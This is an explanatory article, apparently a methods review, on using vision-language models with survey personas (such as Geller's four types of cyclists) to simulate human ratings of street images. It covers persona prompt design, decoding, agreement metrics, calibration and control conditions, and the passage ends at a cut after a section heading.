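# Do vision-language models given survey personas reproduce the judgements of different kinds of respondents?

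## What is being asked of the model, and what would count as success

A vision-language model (VLM) is a computer program that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers have begun to use VLMs as stand-ins for survey respondents. They show the model a picture, tell it to answer as a particular kind of person, and ask for a rating. For example, they might show it a photograph of a four-lane city street with parked cars and no bike lane, and ask "how safe would you feel cycling here?" A bicycle courier and a parent who last rode ten years ago will probably give different answers. A VLM can answer as either of them within seconds, but its two answers may not differ in the way the courier's and the parent's do.

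Giving vision-language models survey personas grew out of text surveys, in which language models filled in questionnaires using the demographics of real groups (researchers call the results silicon samples). In urban planning, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Robots in the City*, had two models compare Seoul street scenes under 500 personas each. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) applies the practice to media research, and *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) applies it to product decisions. Designers and accessibility testers are tempted by it, according to Chen (2026) in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, because checking that a sign is legible to people with poor eyesight, or that deaf viewers can keep up with quick subtitles, normally requires a user study, which takes time and money.

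### The four types of cyclists

Cycling is a good first case because planners already sort people by how they feel about traffic. In *Four Types of Cyclists*, Geller (2006), then the bicycle coordinator for Portland, Oregon, divided the city's residents into four groups by their willingness to use a bicycle for transport. The "strong and fearless" ride whatever the road is like. The "enthused and confident" will share a road with cars but prefer a lane of their own. The "interested but concerned" like cycling and would do more of it if they were less afraid of cars. The "no way no how" group cannot cycle or has no interest in it.

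Geller acknowledged that his numbers rested on one planner's professional experience. He assigned a third of the city to the last group because that "seemed about right", and he expected the borders between the types to blur. Surveys have since tended to support his estimates. In 2011, Dill, a transport researcher at Portland State University, and her colleague Nathan McNeil ran a random phone survey and found 60% of the city's adults in the interested but concerned group, the same share Geller had estimated.

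To sort a real person, Dill and McNeil (2021), in *Four Types of Cyclists Survey Methodology*, use a short series of survey answers:

1. Anyone who would be "very comfortable" cycling on a major four-lane street with on-street parking, traffic at 30 to 35 miles per hour and no bike lane is strong and fearless.
2. Of the rest, anyone who would be very comfortable on the same street with a striped bike lane is enthused and confident.
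3. Of those still left, three kinds of people go into no way no how: those who cannot ride, those who would be very uncomfortable even on a path away from the street, and those who strongly disagree that they would like to travel by bike more.
4. Everyone else is interested but concerned. So is anyone from step 3 who has in fact ridden in the past 30 days.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted cyclists under the same four names by a different method in *Persona-aware and Explainable Bikeability Assessment*, the closest real study to the opening example. They asked 427 cyclists to rate street-view panoramas of Washington DC for safety, comfort and willingness to ride, and later trained a model on the ratings. Each participant also rated their comfort on eight kinds of infrastructure from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated each person's overall comfort and how much it rose from unprotected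 to protected lanes, then used a clustering method to form the groups. Comfort rose by 2.73 points for the interested but concerned, but by only 0.13 for the strong and fearless.

Cabral and Kim (2020), in *An Empirical Reappraisal of the Four Types of Cyclists*, applied Dill and McNeil's method, with some changes to the questions, to 3,208 residents of Edmonton in Canada. The shares vary a good deal from place to place:

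| Type | Portland (Geller's estimate) | Edmonton survey | Washington DC survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and fearless | under 0.5% | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Enthused and confident | 7% | 11.1% | 27.6% |
| Interested but concerned | 60% | 70.3% | 59.3% |
| No way no how | about a third | 13.4% | 4.9% |

Some of this comes from who answered the surveys, and some from the sorting method. The Washington participants were cyclists and the Edmonton ones were volunteers, so neither survey would include many people who refuse to ride. "Interested but concerned" in a persona prompt therefore does not refer to quite the same people in every study.

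The Edmonton data show two further problems with simulating these types. Comfort ratings varied widely within each type, and when Cabral and Kim derived groups from the data instead, three fitted better than four. The types also do not always behave as their names suggest. Only 79.2% of the strong and fearless had cycled in the past year, against 88.3% of the interested but concerned. A larger share of the strong and fearless than of the two middle groups also found separated paths and protected lanes uncomfortable, which Cabral and Kim suspect is because they prefer speed and a direct route. A model that relied only on the labels would probably miss both findings.

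There is also a circularity, because respondents' comfort answers determine their type. Part of any difference between types in street ratings therefore comes from how the types are defined. For example, a "strong and fearless" respondent has already called a busy road without a bike lane very comfortable. If the persona prompt repeats that definition, it gives the model the answer for every photograph of such a road.

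Planners want ratings by type of rider because they design for a particular type. Schultheiss, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Bikeway Selection Guide*, written for the US Federal Highway Administration, say that choosing a "design user profile" is often the first step in judging whether a street suits cycling. They warn that if a city skips this step, its network will typically serve the confident riders. TxDOT's *Planning and Context*, part of the Texas transport department's road design manual, recommends designing for the interested but concerned, since they are the largest group of potential users and a bikeway that meets their needs will generally meet everyone's. An average over all residents is not much help with this, because high ratings from confident riders can give a street a respectable score.

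### What goes into the model and what comes out

In a typical VLM, one component converts the picture into a long series of numbers, and a language model processes those numbers together with the words of the question and produces an answer piece by piece. VLMs appeal to researchers because a researcher can ask a new question in ordinary language without training the model for the task. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) makes this point about street images, and adds that there was little evidence on how well the models match people on subjective qualities.

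A persona prompt is text telling the model to answer as a person with stated attributes. It can be as short as Chen's example, "You have low vision". Jang and colleagues give the model a synthetic person's gender, age, occupation, household income and place of residence, followed by a one-line introduction. A persona card is a persona prompt filled in from one real respondent's recorded profile, so the model's answers can be compared directly with that respondent's. A simulated respondent is the answer, or series of answers, that the model gives under one persona. Researchers use the same photograph for every simulated respondent and change only the text.

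A rating scale is a fixed set of ordered answers. Dai and colleagues used a four-step scale for safety, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"; other studies use seven steps, or any number from 0 to 100. A respondent's answer depends partly on what they felt and partly on how they use scales, so two people who are equally uneasy about a street may tick 1 and 2. In *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026) measured how stable such tendencies are in three collections of human ratings of photographs and paintings. How far a person usually rated above or below the average on other images explained 18 to 31% of the variation in how far individual ratings fell from an image's average. This measure mixes taste with generosity or harshness, which are hard to separate using ratings alone.

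When cyclists see a photograph of a street and are asked "How safe would you feel?", they report their own feelings, so two who disagree can both be answering correctly. The photograph can settle whether the street has a bike lane, but not how safe someone would feel there. Crash statistics can't settle that either, because they measure crashes rather than feelings. The same is true when people judge how beautiful a painting is or how annoying badly split subtitles are. As Dai and colleagues observe, the ground truth for such tasks consists of individual judgements, and a model can only be right or wrong about what people say.

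People do agree to some extent, but group averages agree much more closely than individuals do. In Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's three collections, the expected agreement was between 0.19 and 0.47 for two single raters and between 0.84 and 0.96 for the averages of two separate groups of raters, where 1 is perfect. Averaging cancels most individual differences, so an average is a much steadier target than any one viewer's rating.

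### Four things "reproduce" can mean

A claim that a model reproduces human ratings may therefore refer to quite different achievements:

- The *image mean* is the average rating that all respondents give one image.
- The *group gap* is the difference between the averages of two respondent types.
- The *spread within a group* is how much people of the same type differ from one another about the same image.
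- The *individual's answer* is what one particular person said about one particular image.

The invented ratings below show how much these can differ. Two confident riders and two concerned riders rate three images from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe), and a model rates the same images under a persona for each rider.

| Image | Confident riders | Concerned riders | Image mean | Group gap | Model, four personas |
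|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy road, no bike lane | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Busy road, painted lane | 5, 3 | 3, 1 | 3 | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Path away from traffic | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 4 | 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

The model's mean rating for each image is exactly right, and it would look like a complete success in a study that reported only those means. But it shows no gap between the groups on either road, where the real gap is two points, and no spread within either group. It matches three of the twelve individual answers, about as many as random guessing on a five-point scale would. The personas contributed nothing, since asking the same question without a persona could have produced the same 2, 3 and 4.

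A better model might answer 3 for confident riders and 1 for concerned riders on the first road, 4 and 2 on the second, and 4 for everybody on the path. The gaps would now be correct as well, but the model would still give identical answers for the two riders in each group. This loss of variation within groups is one form of what researchers call flattening. A third model might spread its answers out as the real ones do, but swap the two riders in each group. Every average and spread would then be right, but the individual answers would be wrong wherever the two riders disagreed.

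A model that gets every individual answer right will also get the other three right, but success on those three implies little about individual answers. A model can also get the group gaps right while getting the image means wrong, for example if its ratings are all too high by the same amount.

It is also easy to mistake the existence of a gap for a correct one. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (2026) cautions that differences between personas may come from superficial wording or from stereotyped associations in the model. A gap can even point the wrong way. In the study by Jang and colleagues, women chose a street with a humanoid robot as safer than the same street without one in 24% of trials, and men in 32%. One of the two models showed the same ordering between female and male personas, and the other reversed it. (With 12 women and 13 men, the human gap is itself shaky.)

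The model also has to produce the gap on the right images. In the invented table, the concerned riders' ratings are two points lower on both roads and no lower on the path. A model that lowered their ratings by the same amount on every image would correctly show them as timid, but it would be useless to the planner, who has to choose between a painted lane and a separate path.

What counts as success depends on how the model's ratings will be used. A city that wants to rank its streets by how safe they feel to residents in general needs the average rating for each image. A planner designing for "interested but concerned" cyclists needs that group's average to be right for each street. To estimate how many of them would still refuse to ride, the planner also needs the spread of ratings, because an average of 3 could mean that everyone is lukewarm or that half the group would never ride there.

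Matching each person's answer matters most when an average would hide the people a test is meant to protect. Two readers with the same eyesight score on a letter chart can differ in the smallest print they can read, as Chen points out, and a sign that suits their average may fail one of them. Matching individuals is also the hardest standard to meet, and an exact match is too much to expect when two real viewers agree only weakly. Even allowing for that, a model can fall far short. In Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's study, a real viewer gave one photograph 1 out of 10, while every simulated viewer gave it 8.

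## How a persona prompt is written and a rating obtained

To have a model rate a street as a nervous cyclist would, a researcher has to decide what to tell it about the cyclist, how to word the question, and how to get a single number from its output. Any of these choices can change the rating, or hide a change that the persona caused. The researcher also has to decide whether the model should answer as the cyclist or estimate how such cyclists would answer.

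### Where the persona comes from

The simplest source is a list of attributes. To build their personas, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, crossed two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personality types, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. A model then judged the mood of 50 urban photographs under each one. In paraphrase, the prompt reads:

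> Your profile is as follows. Gender: female. Economic status: low income. Politics: progressive. Personality: analytical. You really are this person, not an AI. Judge the picture as she would, stay in character, and don't apologise for your opinions.

Crossing the attributes pairs each income level with every combination of the others, so a difference between rich and poor personas can't come from their politics. But the method assumes that the label "low income" affects a model's judgement of a street the way having little money affects a person's. It also gives all 24 combinations equal weight, though they aren't equally common in any real city, so the average over them is not an estimate for any real population.

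Other studies vary one attribute at a time. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (Beneduce, Lepri and Luca, 2025) uses personas defined by gender, age or race, and changes only the opening sentence of the prompt. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) adds a single gender, age band or education level to a standard question about a photograph. If the prompt specifies only that the viewer is female, the model has to fill in her age, country and tastes from its training data, or ignore them.

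A persona card is based on a real respondent. For one collection of photographs, a card written by Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad might describe a woman aged 22–25 with a university education who is competent in art, a beginner at photography, and scores 8 out of 10 (high) on extraversion, followed by her scores on four more personality traits. The template leaves out any field that the rater left blank. This method assumes that the original survey recorded whatever makes people's ratings differ. A card would not show that a rater is tired of sunsets, and two raters with the same recorded profile get the same card however much they disagree. Chen's cards for readers with low vision are more directly related to the task, since they state each reader's letter-chart score, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis.

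Personas can also come from a typology of attitudes. Dai and colleagues describe an "interested but concerned" cyclist to the model as someone who would ride more if separated from traffic and who needs protected lanes to feel safe. The model can then rate a street low just because it has no protected lane, which is the circularity problem. The description also has to fit everyone in the type. The prompt for one of the four types, "no way no how", describes non-cyclists, but the people it represents were cyclists who reported low comfort.

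The least detailed personas are regional. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models (2026)*, three models scored 3,000 street scenes on qualities such as safety, wealth and beauty, once under a neutral prompt and once under each of seven regional contexts. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad had to use similarly brief personas for people who voted on AI-generated images, because the records contained only each voter's country and language. One persona might read "a person from India who speaks English". Using regional personas means assuming that people in a region share a way of judging pictures that is detectable despite their differences in age, income and taste.

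### Wording the question

The same facts about a person can go into a prompt in several ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers on text models and found three common ways of assigning the role:

- *Direct*: "You are a Hispanic woman."
- *Third person*: "Think of a Hispanic woman."
- *Interview*: an interviewer asks about gender and ethnicity, an interviewee answers, and the model continues as the interviewee.

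They also found three ways of signalling the demographics: plain words, labelled fields (as in the 24-persona prompt), or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". They tested all nine combinations, each in two phrasings, on five openly available models.

Prompt wording had a large effect on free text. When a direct English prompt gave Gemma-3-27B a Hispanic persona in plain words, the model wrote 36.5% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English. It wrote all of them in English when the prompt used the interview format. But Llama-3.1-8B switched language slightly more often in the interview format (12.6% against 8.3%). Interviews and names reduced the number of words that distinguished a group's self-descriptions from those of white or male personas.

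The wording of the prompt had a much smaller effect on multiple-choice answers. Lutz and colleagues had the models answer 100 opinion-poll questions and compared the simulated answers with those of the real group using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. For the best model, the distance averaged 0.14 under most wordings and 0.12 for interviews that stated the demographics in words or fields. Random answers scored 0.25, and two of the five models did worse. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the wording. Rating an image is more like answering a poll than writing a self-description, so the poll result is probably the better guide here, though none of these tests included images.

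#### What changes besides the persona

To measure a persona's effect, researchers compare it with a persona-free prompt, but that prompt usually assigns a role too. da Silva and colleagues tell the model to be an impartial annotator with no personal or demographic perspective. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad tell it to judge as a typical viewer would, while their persona prompt invites the model to let the viewer's traits shape "how critical or generous" its ratings are. If the two prompts produce different ratings, the cause could be the word "generous" rather than the persona description. Beneduce and colleagues change only the opening sentence, which makes their comparison cleaner.

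Dai and colleagues' comparison between models has a similar problem. They address their own trained model as a cyclist of the given type, but they address GPT-4o, which they did not train, as an expert in cycling infrastructure who considers how such a cyclist would see the street. This change of role could explain some of the difference between the two models, though training on human ratings presumably explains more of it.

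#### The answer scale

A coarse rating scale can completely hide a difference between groups. Beneduce and colleagues let the model answer only "Safe" or "Unsafe". Li and colleagues allow "positive", "normal" or "negative", and convert human ratings from 1 to 5 into the same labels by dividing the scale into equal thirds. Ratings of 2.4 and 3.6 both become "normal", so two groups more than a point apart can look identical. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad instead give the model the scale the human raters used, which in one collection runs from 0 to 100. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* averages 17 items, each rated on a seven-point scale, so the final score can change in steps of about 0.06.

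#### Comments, reasoning and examples

Most of these prompts ask for words as well as a rating. The order matters because each part of a model's answer can depend only on what came before it. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad ask for the scores first and a one-sentence comment last, so the comment can't have influenced the scores, even if it sounds like the reason for them. Dai and colleagues' longest prompt has the model describe the street and the factors that matter before rating it. One of their two shorter prompts asks for factors and ratings, and the other asks for ratings alone.

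A prompt can also ask for the difference that researchers then measure. The 24-persona template tells the model to keep the persona out of its caption but to justify its rating as the persona would. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, which uses the same template, reports that personas changed the justifications much more than the captions. At least some of that difference comes from the model following instructions. The template also gives every persona, progressive or conservative, the same sample answer, in which a street full of rubble is rated "Negative" and the justification is a complaint about the mess left by marches downtown.

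In the study of short videos, giving the models three worked examples, each pairing a different video with a real participant's answers, raised the agreement between simulated and real participants from 0.14 to 0.23 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0.14 to 0.19 for Qwen 3 Omni. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini's agreement to 0.07 and left Qwen's at 0.14. The researchers suggest that people may rate a video on a quick impression, while explicit reasoning makes the model behave more like an analyst. Gemini's ratings stayed too low even when the researchers reversed the direction of the answer options, so the layout of the scale didn't cause that error.

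An example taken from the person being simulated gives the model part of the answer. Chen showed models one sentence at two print sizes, one above and one below the smallest size a reader could read. This reduced the models' errors, but no more than a simple rule using the same two sizes would have.

### Turning probabilities into a rating

A language model doesn't produce a rating directly. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks one. For a rating, the important step is the one that produces the number. Suppose a model is about to rate a street from 1 to 5, and only 3, 4 and 5 have any real chance:

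| | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 3 | .30 | .40 |
| Probability of 4 | .45 | .42 |
| Probability of 5 | .25 | .18 |
| Mean rating | 3.95 | 3.78 |
| Greedy answer | 4 | 4 |

The persona lowered the mean by 0.17. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, returns 4 both times, so the shift does not appear in the rating. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a shift. If the persona had moved the probabilities slightly further, to .42, .40 and .18, the mean would be 3.76, but the greedy answer would drop a full point to 3.

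The alternative is to pick an answer at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. The computer raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power, which strongly favours the most likely answer. The persona-free probabilities of .30, .45 and .25 become about .02, .98 and .00, while the persona's, which were closer together, become about .38, .62 and .00. The two means are now 3.99 and 3.62, so the gap has more than doubled. Low temperatures distort the persona's effect, enlarging or shrinking it depending on how close the leading answers were.

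Sampling at a temperature of 1 preserves the gap on average but needs many answers. In this example, each condition would need about 150 independent answers before a difference of 0.17 was twice its standard error. A researcher with access to the probabilities can skip the sampling and calculate the mean from them, as Lutz and colleagues did for the opinion polls. (If the model reasons in writing first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so one reading isn't enough.)

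Even the full probabilities may contain little variety. Llama-3.3-70B gave a single answer a probability above .999 in 88% of Lutz and colleagues' cases. It often identified the answer most of a group preferred, but real groups are rarely so unanimous. Sampling from such probabilities would return the same answer almost every time.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad requested a temperature of 0.7, but the model's built-in settings kept only the most probable token at each step, so decoding was greedy. They point out that their tests therefore can't detect a card that shifts the probabilities without changing which score is most probable. Their two persona runs still differed on 12 to 21% of ratings, probably because of small numerical differences between batches of calculations.

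#### Why 50 "agents" are not 50 respondents

da Silva and colleagues ran each of their 24 personas 50 times on every image and called each run an agent, for 1,200 agents and 60,000 planned answers. The agents of one persona had the same prompt, a temperature of 0.1 and the same random seed. A seed is the number that starts off a computer's random choices, so the same seed with the same probabilities leads to the same choices. Fifty such runs should produce 50 identical answers. As da Silva and colleagues acknowledge, the only remaining source of variation was tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic.

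In the median case, 98% of a persona's 50 answers to an image were the same. The average was lower, at 87%, perhaps because rounding can change the answer when two options are almost tied. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* found that repeated runs at a temperature of 0 matched character for character.

So the 50 agents for each persona are really one simulated respondent answering the same question 50 times. The 60,000 answers contain little more information than 1,200 would (24 personas × 50 images), and a significance test that treats them all as independent will detect differences too small to matter. *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* handles this better by using the 50 images as the unit of comparison.

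Different seeds and a higher temperature would make the 50 answers more varied. But all 50 would still be drawn from the model's probabilities for one persona, and the spread of those probabilities may not match the spread of opinion among real people with low incomes and progressive politics. Checking this requires human ratings.

### Answering as a person or estimating a group

All of the above assumes that the model should play the respondent. It can also stay in its own role and estimate how a group would respond. Chen writes the two procedures as M(x, p) and M(x, q), where M is the model, x is the image, p is a persona with the original question, and q is a question about how a group answered. For the cycling example, the two prompts might be:

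- *Persona answer*: "You are an interested but concerned cyclist. How safe would you feel here, from 1 to 4?"
- *Group estimate*: "What percentage of interested but concerned cyclists would give this street each rating from 1 to 4?"

The first might return 2, while the second might return 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%, which gives a mean of 1.8 and shows that nearly half the group would choose the lowest rating. A planner can therefore find out how many people would refuse to ride there from one call to the model. Greedy decoding is also less of a problem, because the answer includes the spread without repeated sampling.

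However, a group estimate doesn't contain individual answers, so it can't be compared with what one viewer said. Separate estimates for two streets also don't show whether the same people fear both. Persona answers can make both comparisons possible and include comments in a respondent's voice, as long as the persona describes a particular person and the model uses the description.

The two procedures also test different abilities. A correct estimate shows that the model has learned something about how a group answers, but it may have learned this from published research without seeing the image as the group does. Chen therefore scores estimates separately from persona answers, and found that models could estimate effects of blur and optical illusions that were mostly missing from their own answers. Good group estimates are no evidence that a model's persona answers will be good, or the reverse.

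Some prompts ask the model to estimate how a person would answer, rather than to answer as that person. The short-video study gives the model one participant's profile and asks it to predict that participant's ratings. The third-person format ("Think of a Hispanic woman") is similar. In Lutz and colleagues' opinion polls, the best model scored 0.14 with both the direct and the third-person format, so the choice of format made little difference in that test.

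## How simulated ratings are compared with human ones

Suppose a city asks 200 cyclists to rate 50 photographs of streets, and a VLM rates the same photographs using a persona card for each cyclist. Researchers can score the match between the two sets of ratings in several ways, but the scores often disagree because each one misses certain errors. The model might also have scored just as well without the personas, so researchers need control conditions to test whether the personas made a difference.

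### Measuring agreement

In the invented example below, people give five images average ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale. Four models rate the same images:

| Model's ratings | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Absolute-agreement ICC | SD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (one point low) | 1.0 | 1.00 | .83 | 1.0 |
| 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 (half the spread) | 0.6 | 1.00 | .83 | 0.5 |
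| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 (no spread) | 1.2 | undefined | .00 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 6 (right spread, wrong images) | 1.6 | .00 | .00 | 1.0 |

The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the model's misses. If m is the model's rating of an image, h the human rating and n the number of images, then:

MAE = Σ|m − h| / n

The result is in points on the rating scale, so it is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the model's ratings are too high or too low. It also favours cautious answers. The model that always answers 4 has a smaller error than the one in the last row, though neither distinguishes good images from bad ones. A model should therefore at least have a smaller error than a constant answer, such as the average human rating. Before any correction, the simulated viewers in Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's study did not do so on any of the three collections.

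The *correlation* (Pearson's r) measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line. With m̄ and h̄ for the averages:

r = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √(Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²)

Simulated ratings can have a correlation of 1 with human ratings even if they are all a point too low or compressed into half the range. A city could still use them to rank its streets, but not to count how many feel unsafe. Correlation also depends on the choice of images. Motorways and parks are easy to tell apart, so a model's ratings will usually correlate better with people's on a mixture of the two than on twenty similar residential streets.

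The *absolute-agreement intraclass correlation* (ICC) takes the level of the ratings into account as well. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write it as a ratio of variances. Applied to image ratings, it is:

ICC = image variance / (image variance + bias variance + noise variance)

Image variance is the real variation among the images. Bias variance comes from one rater being higher overall than another (here, the raters are the model and the human average), and noise is everything else. For the model that is one point low, the three estimates are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so the ICC is 2.5/3.0, or .83. The model with half the spread has no bias but some noise, and its ICC is also .83, so the ICC alone can't distinguish the two faults. Liljequist and colleagues recommend also reporting the *consistency* ICC, which leaves out the bias term. It rises to 1.00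 for the first model, which indicates a shift, but is only .80 for the second, so it gives no sign of a shift there.

Whether to measure consistency or absolute agreement depends on how the ratings will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the example of choosing photographs of faces. Researchers need only consistency to pick the highest and lowest rated faces, but they need absolute agreement to pick every face above a fixed score.

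These measures can rank models differently. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Qwen 3 Omni had a lower mean absolute error than Gemini 3 Flash (1.12 vs. 1.27), but Gemini's ratings correlated more strongly with individual human ratings (.38 vs. .24). The absolute-agreement ICC was .14 for both. Gemini better predicted which ratings would be high, but its average rating was 2.66, compared with 3.51 for people. Qwen's ratings clustered near the middle of the scale.

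The *SD ratio* detects this kind of clustering. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely ratings spread around their average, and the ratio is the simulated SD divided by the human one. Qwen's was .82/1.43, or .57, so its ratings had a little over half the human spread. Ratings can have a ratio near 1 and still be wrong, as the last row of the table shows.

It also matters which ratings go into the SD. Qwen's figure pools all viewers and all videos, so it can't show whether the model's ratings vary too little between videos or between viewers. A model could reach a pooled ratio of 1 by exaggerating the difference between good and bad streets while giving every simulated cyclist the same answer. To measure flattening within a group, researchers have to compare the SD among people of one type who rated the same image with the SD among their simulated counterparts.

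#### Kappa, for answers in categories

When the answers are labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", researchers often use *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of ratings expected to match if the model and the people used each label as often as they did, but chose labels independently of each other. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

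Plain kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad. For ordered labels, researchers can use weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than distant ones. Suppose people label five images negative, slightly negative, neutral, slightly positive and positive, and a model labels them negative, negative, slightly negative, positive and positive. Two of the five labels match and chance agreement is .20, so plain kappa is (.40 − .20)/.80 = .25, which is poor. Quadratic weighting penalizes each miss by the square of the number of steps between the two labels. The average squared miss is 0.6, against 5.4 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.6/5.4 = .89, which is excellent.

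da Silva and colleagues used a different weighting for each version of their task, which makes their kappas easy to misread. With their personas, kappa was .62 for deciding whether a scene was negative (unweighted), .45 with three labels (linear weighting, which counts the steps without squaring them) and .79 with five labels (quadratic). Read in sequence, these numbers suggest that the model did best on the finest scale. But its macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal importance and no credit for near misses, fell from .81 to .59 to .31. The model usually got the direction of the mood right and its strength wrong.

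Kappa can also show whether a model and a person fail on the same images, and Chen uses it this way by applying it to right and wrong answers. If a model and a person each miss 40 of 100 photographs, they will both be right or both be wrong by chance on 52% of them (.6 × .6 + .4 × .4). If they share 25 of those misses and each make 15 that the other doesn't, they actually agree on 70%, and kappa is .18/.48, or about .38.

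### How well people agree with each other

An ICC of .14 can be judged against the agreement between two similar people, which may not be much higher. To calculate this human agreement reference, the short-video researchers picked two participants with matching profiles for each video, put one in each of two groups, and measured the agreement between the groups. The average ICC over 10,000 repetitions was .29. This is a suitable comparison for a persona card because the matched participants share roughly the facts that a card would contain.

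A model can exceed the human reference because it doesn't need to imitate the second person's quirks. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at .25 because they share a view of the images and differ only by unrelated quirks. A model that predicted the shared view perfectly would correlate with either person at the square root of .25, which is .50. A model that only matches the human reference can therefore still have a lot of room for improvement.

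*Split-half reliability* is a related check on the human data. Researchers randomly divide the respondents into two halves, calculate each image's average rating in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Larger groups give steadier averages, so the full sample is more reliable than either half. The usual correction is the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which converts a correlation of .60 between halves into a reliability of .75 for the full sample.

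The same method can measure how reliably people differ if researchers split the images instead, and check whether someone who gives high ratings on one half also does so on the other. Chen did both for a task in which viewers chose between two ways of breaking a subtitle into lines. Reliability was .84 for the subtitles and .88 for the viewers. Some viewers therefore had a consistently stronger preference for well-split lines than others, and a model whose simulated viewers are all alike fails to reproduce this real difference. If the reliability for viewers had been near zero, most of the differences between them would have been noise, which a model could hardly be expected to reproduce.

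Researchers sometimes keep only the images on which people agree, which can make a model look much better. In da Silva and colleagues' study, each image had labels from five people, who chose from five options. The personas' macro F1 was .31 on the 36 images where at least three people chose the same label. It was 1.00 on the images where all five agreed, but there were only four of these, all from the two ends of the scale. As da Silva and colleagues point out, the perfect score came from the filtering.

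Their reference was also the most common label among all raters, regardless of background. If progressive and conservative viewers label a street differently, a perfect simulation of both would disagree with that label at least half the time. Agreement with it shows how well a model predicts the typical rating of each image. To test the personas, researchers need ratings from people who match them.

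### Ruling out other explanations

Researchers first need to rule out that the model would have given the same ratings without a persona, so they also run a persona-free prompt. Both conditions should use the same wording and number of answers, because an average over many answers is usually steadier than one over few. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad made one persona-free call for every human rating, as they did with personas. Da Silva and colleagues had about 1,194 persona answers for each image but only five persona-free ones. This imbalance should have favoured the persona answers, if anything, but the persona-free answers agreed with human ratings at least as well.

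Chen looked for traces of a persona inside openly available models. Because adding any text to a prompt may change a model's output, one of Chen's comparisons used an unrelated persona of the same length.

#### Calibration

Models also tend to overuse certain scores on a scale. In Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's study, the model's most common score made up 34 to 56% of its ratings, depending on the collection, while people's most common score made up 5 to 30% of theirs. Calibration corrects this by fitting the model's scores to human ratings. The study used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting conversion in which a higher model score never becomes a lower predicted rating.

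For example, suppose people gave an average of 5.0 to images the model rated 6, 5.6 to those it rated 7, and 5.4 to those it rated 8. The last two averages are in the wrong order, so the method merges them. If the model gave equally many 7s and 8s, a 6 becomes 5.0, while a 7 and an 8 both become 5.5. This corrects the level and spread of the ratings, but it can't put images in a better order or distinguish between two viewers if the model gave them the same score.

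Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad fitted their calibration on a random half of the images, applied it to the other half, and then swapped the halves, because a calibration fitted to the same ratings it predicts would look more accurate than it is. They also calibrated the persona-free ratings this way, which changed the conclusion for one collection of photographs. Before calibration, the error in the image means was .110 with personas and .124 without (on a scale from 0 to 1), so the personas seemed to help. After calibration, it was .063 with personas and .061 without. Calibrating only the persona ratings would have made personas appear to roughly halve the error, from .124 to .063.

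A calibrated result shows how well a model can do once a survey exists, so it is of little use to a city that hopes to avoid running one. A conversion fitted on other data may help. When Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad applied a conversion fitted on paintings to a separate collection of photographs, the error fell from .184 to .070. A conversion fitted on the photographs themselves reduced the error to .062.

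#### Shuffled profiles

A set of personas might improve the overall distribution of ratings without matching individual participants. To test this, researchers can keep the same profiles but assign them to the wrong participants. If a model uses the personal details in a profile, agreement with the participants' ratings should fall. In the short-video study, researchers shuffled the profiles three times, and agreement fell from .14 to .02 for Gemini but only to .12 for Qwen.

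Shuffling the profiles is informative only if they help predict people's ratings. To check this, the researchers trained a conventional prediction model (a random forest) on features of the videos, then added the profiles. The profiles explained another 2.6 percentage points of the variation in ratings. The improvement was small but consistent across 100 random splits of the participants, so a model that used the profiles well could have predicted ratings slightly better.

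#### A simple rule

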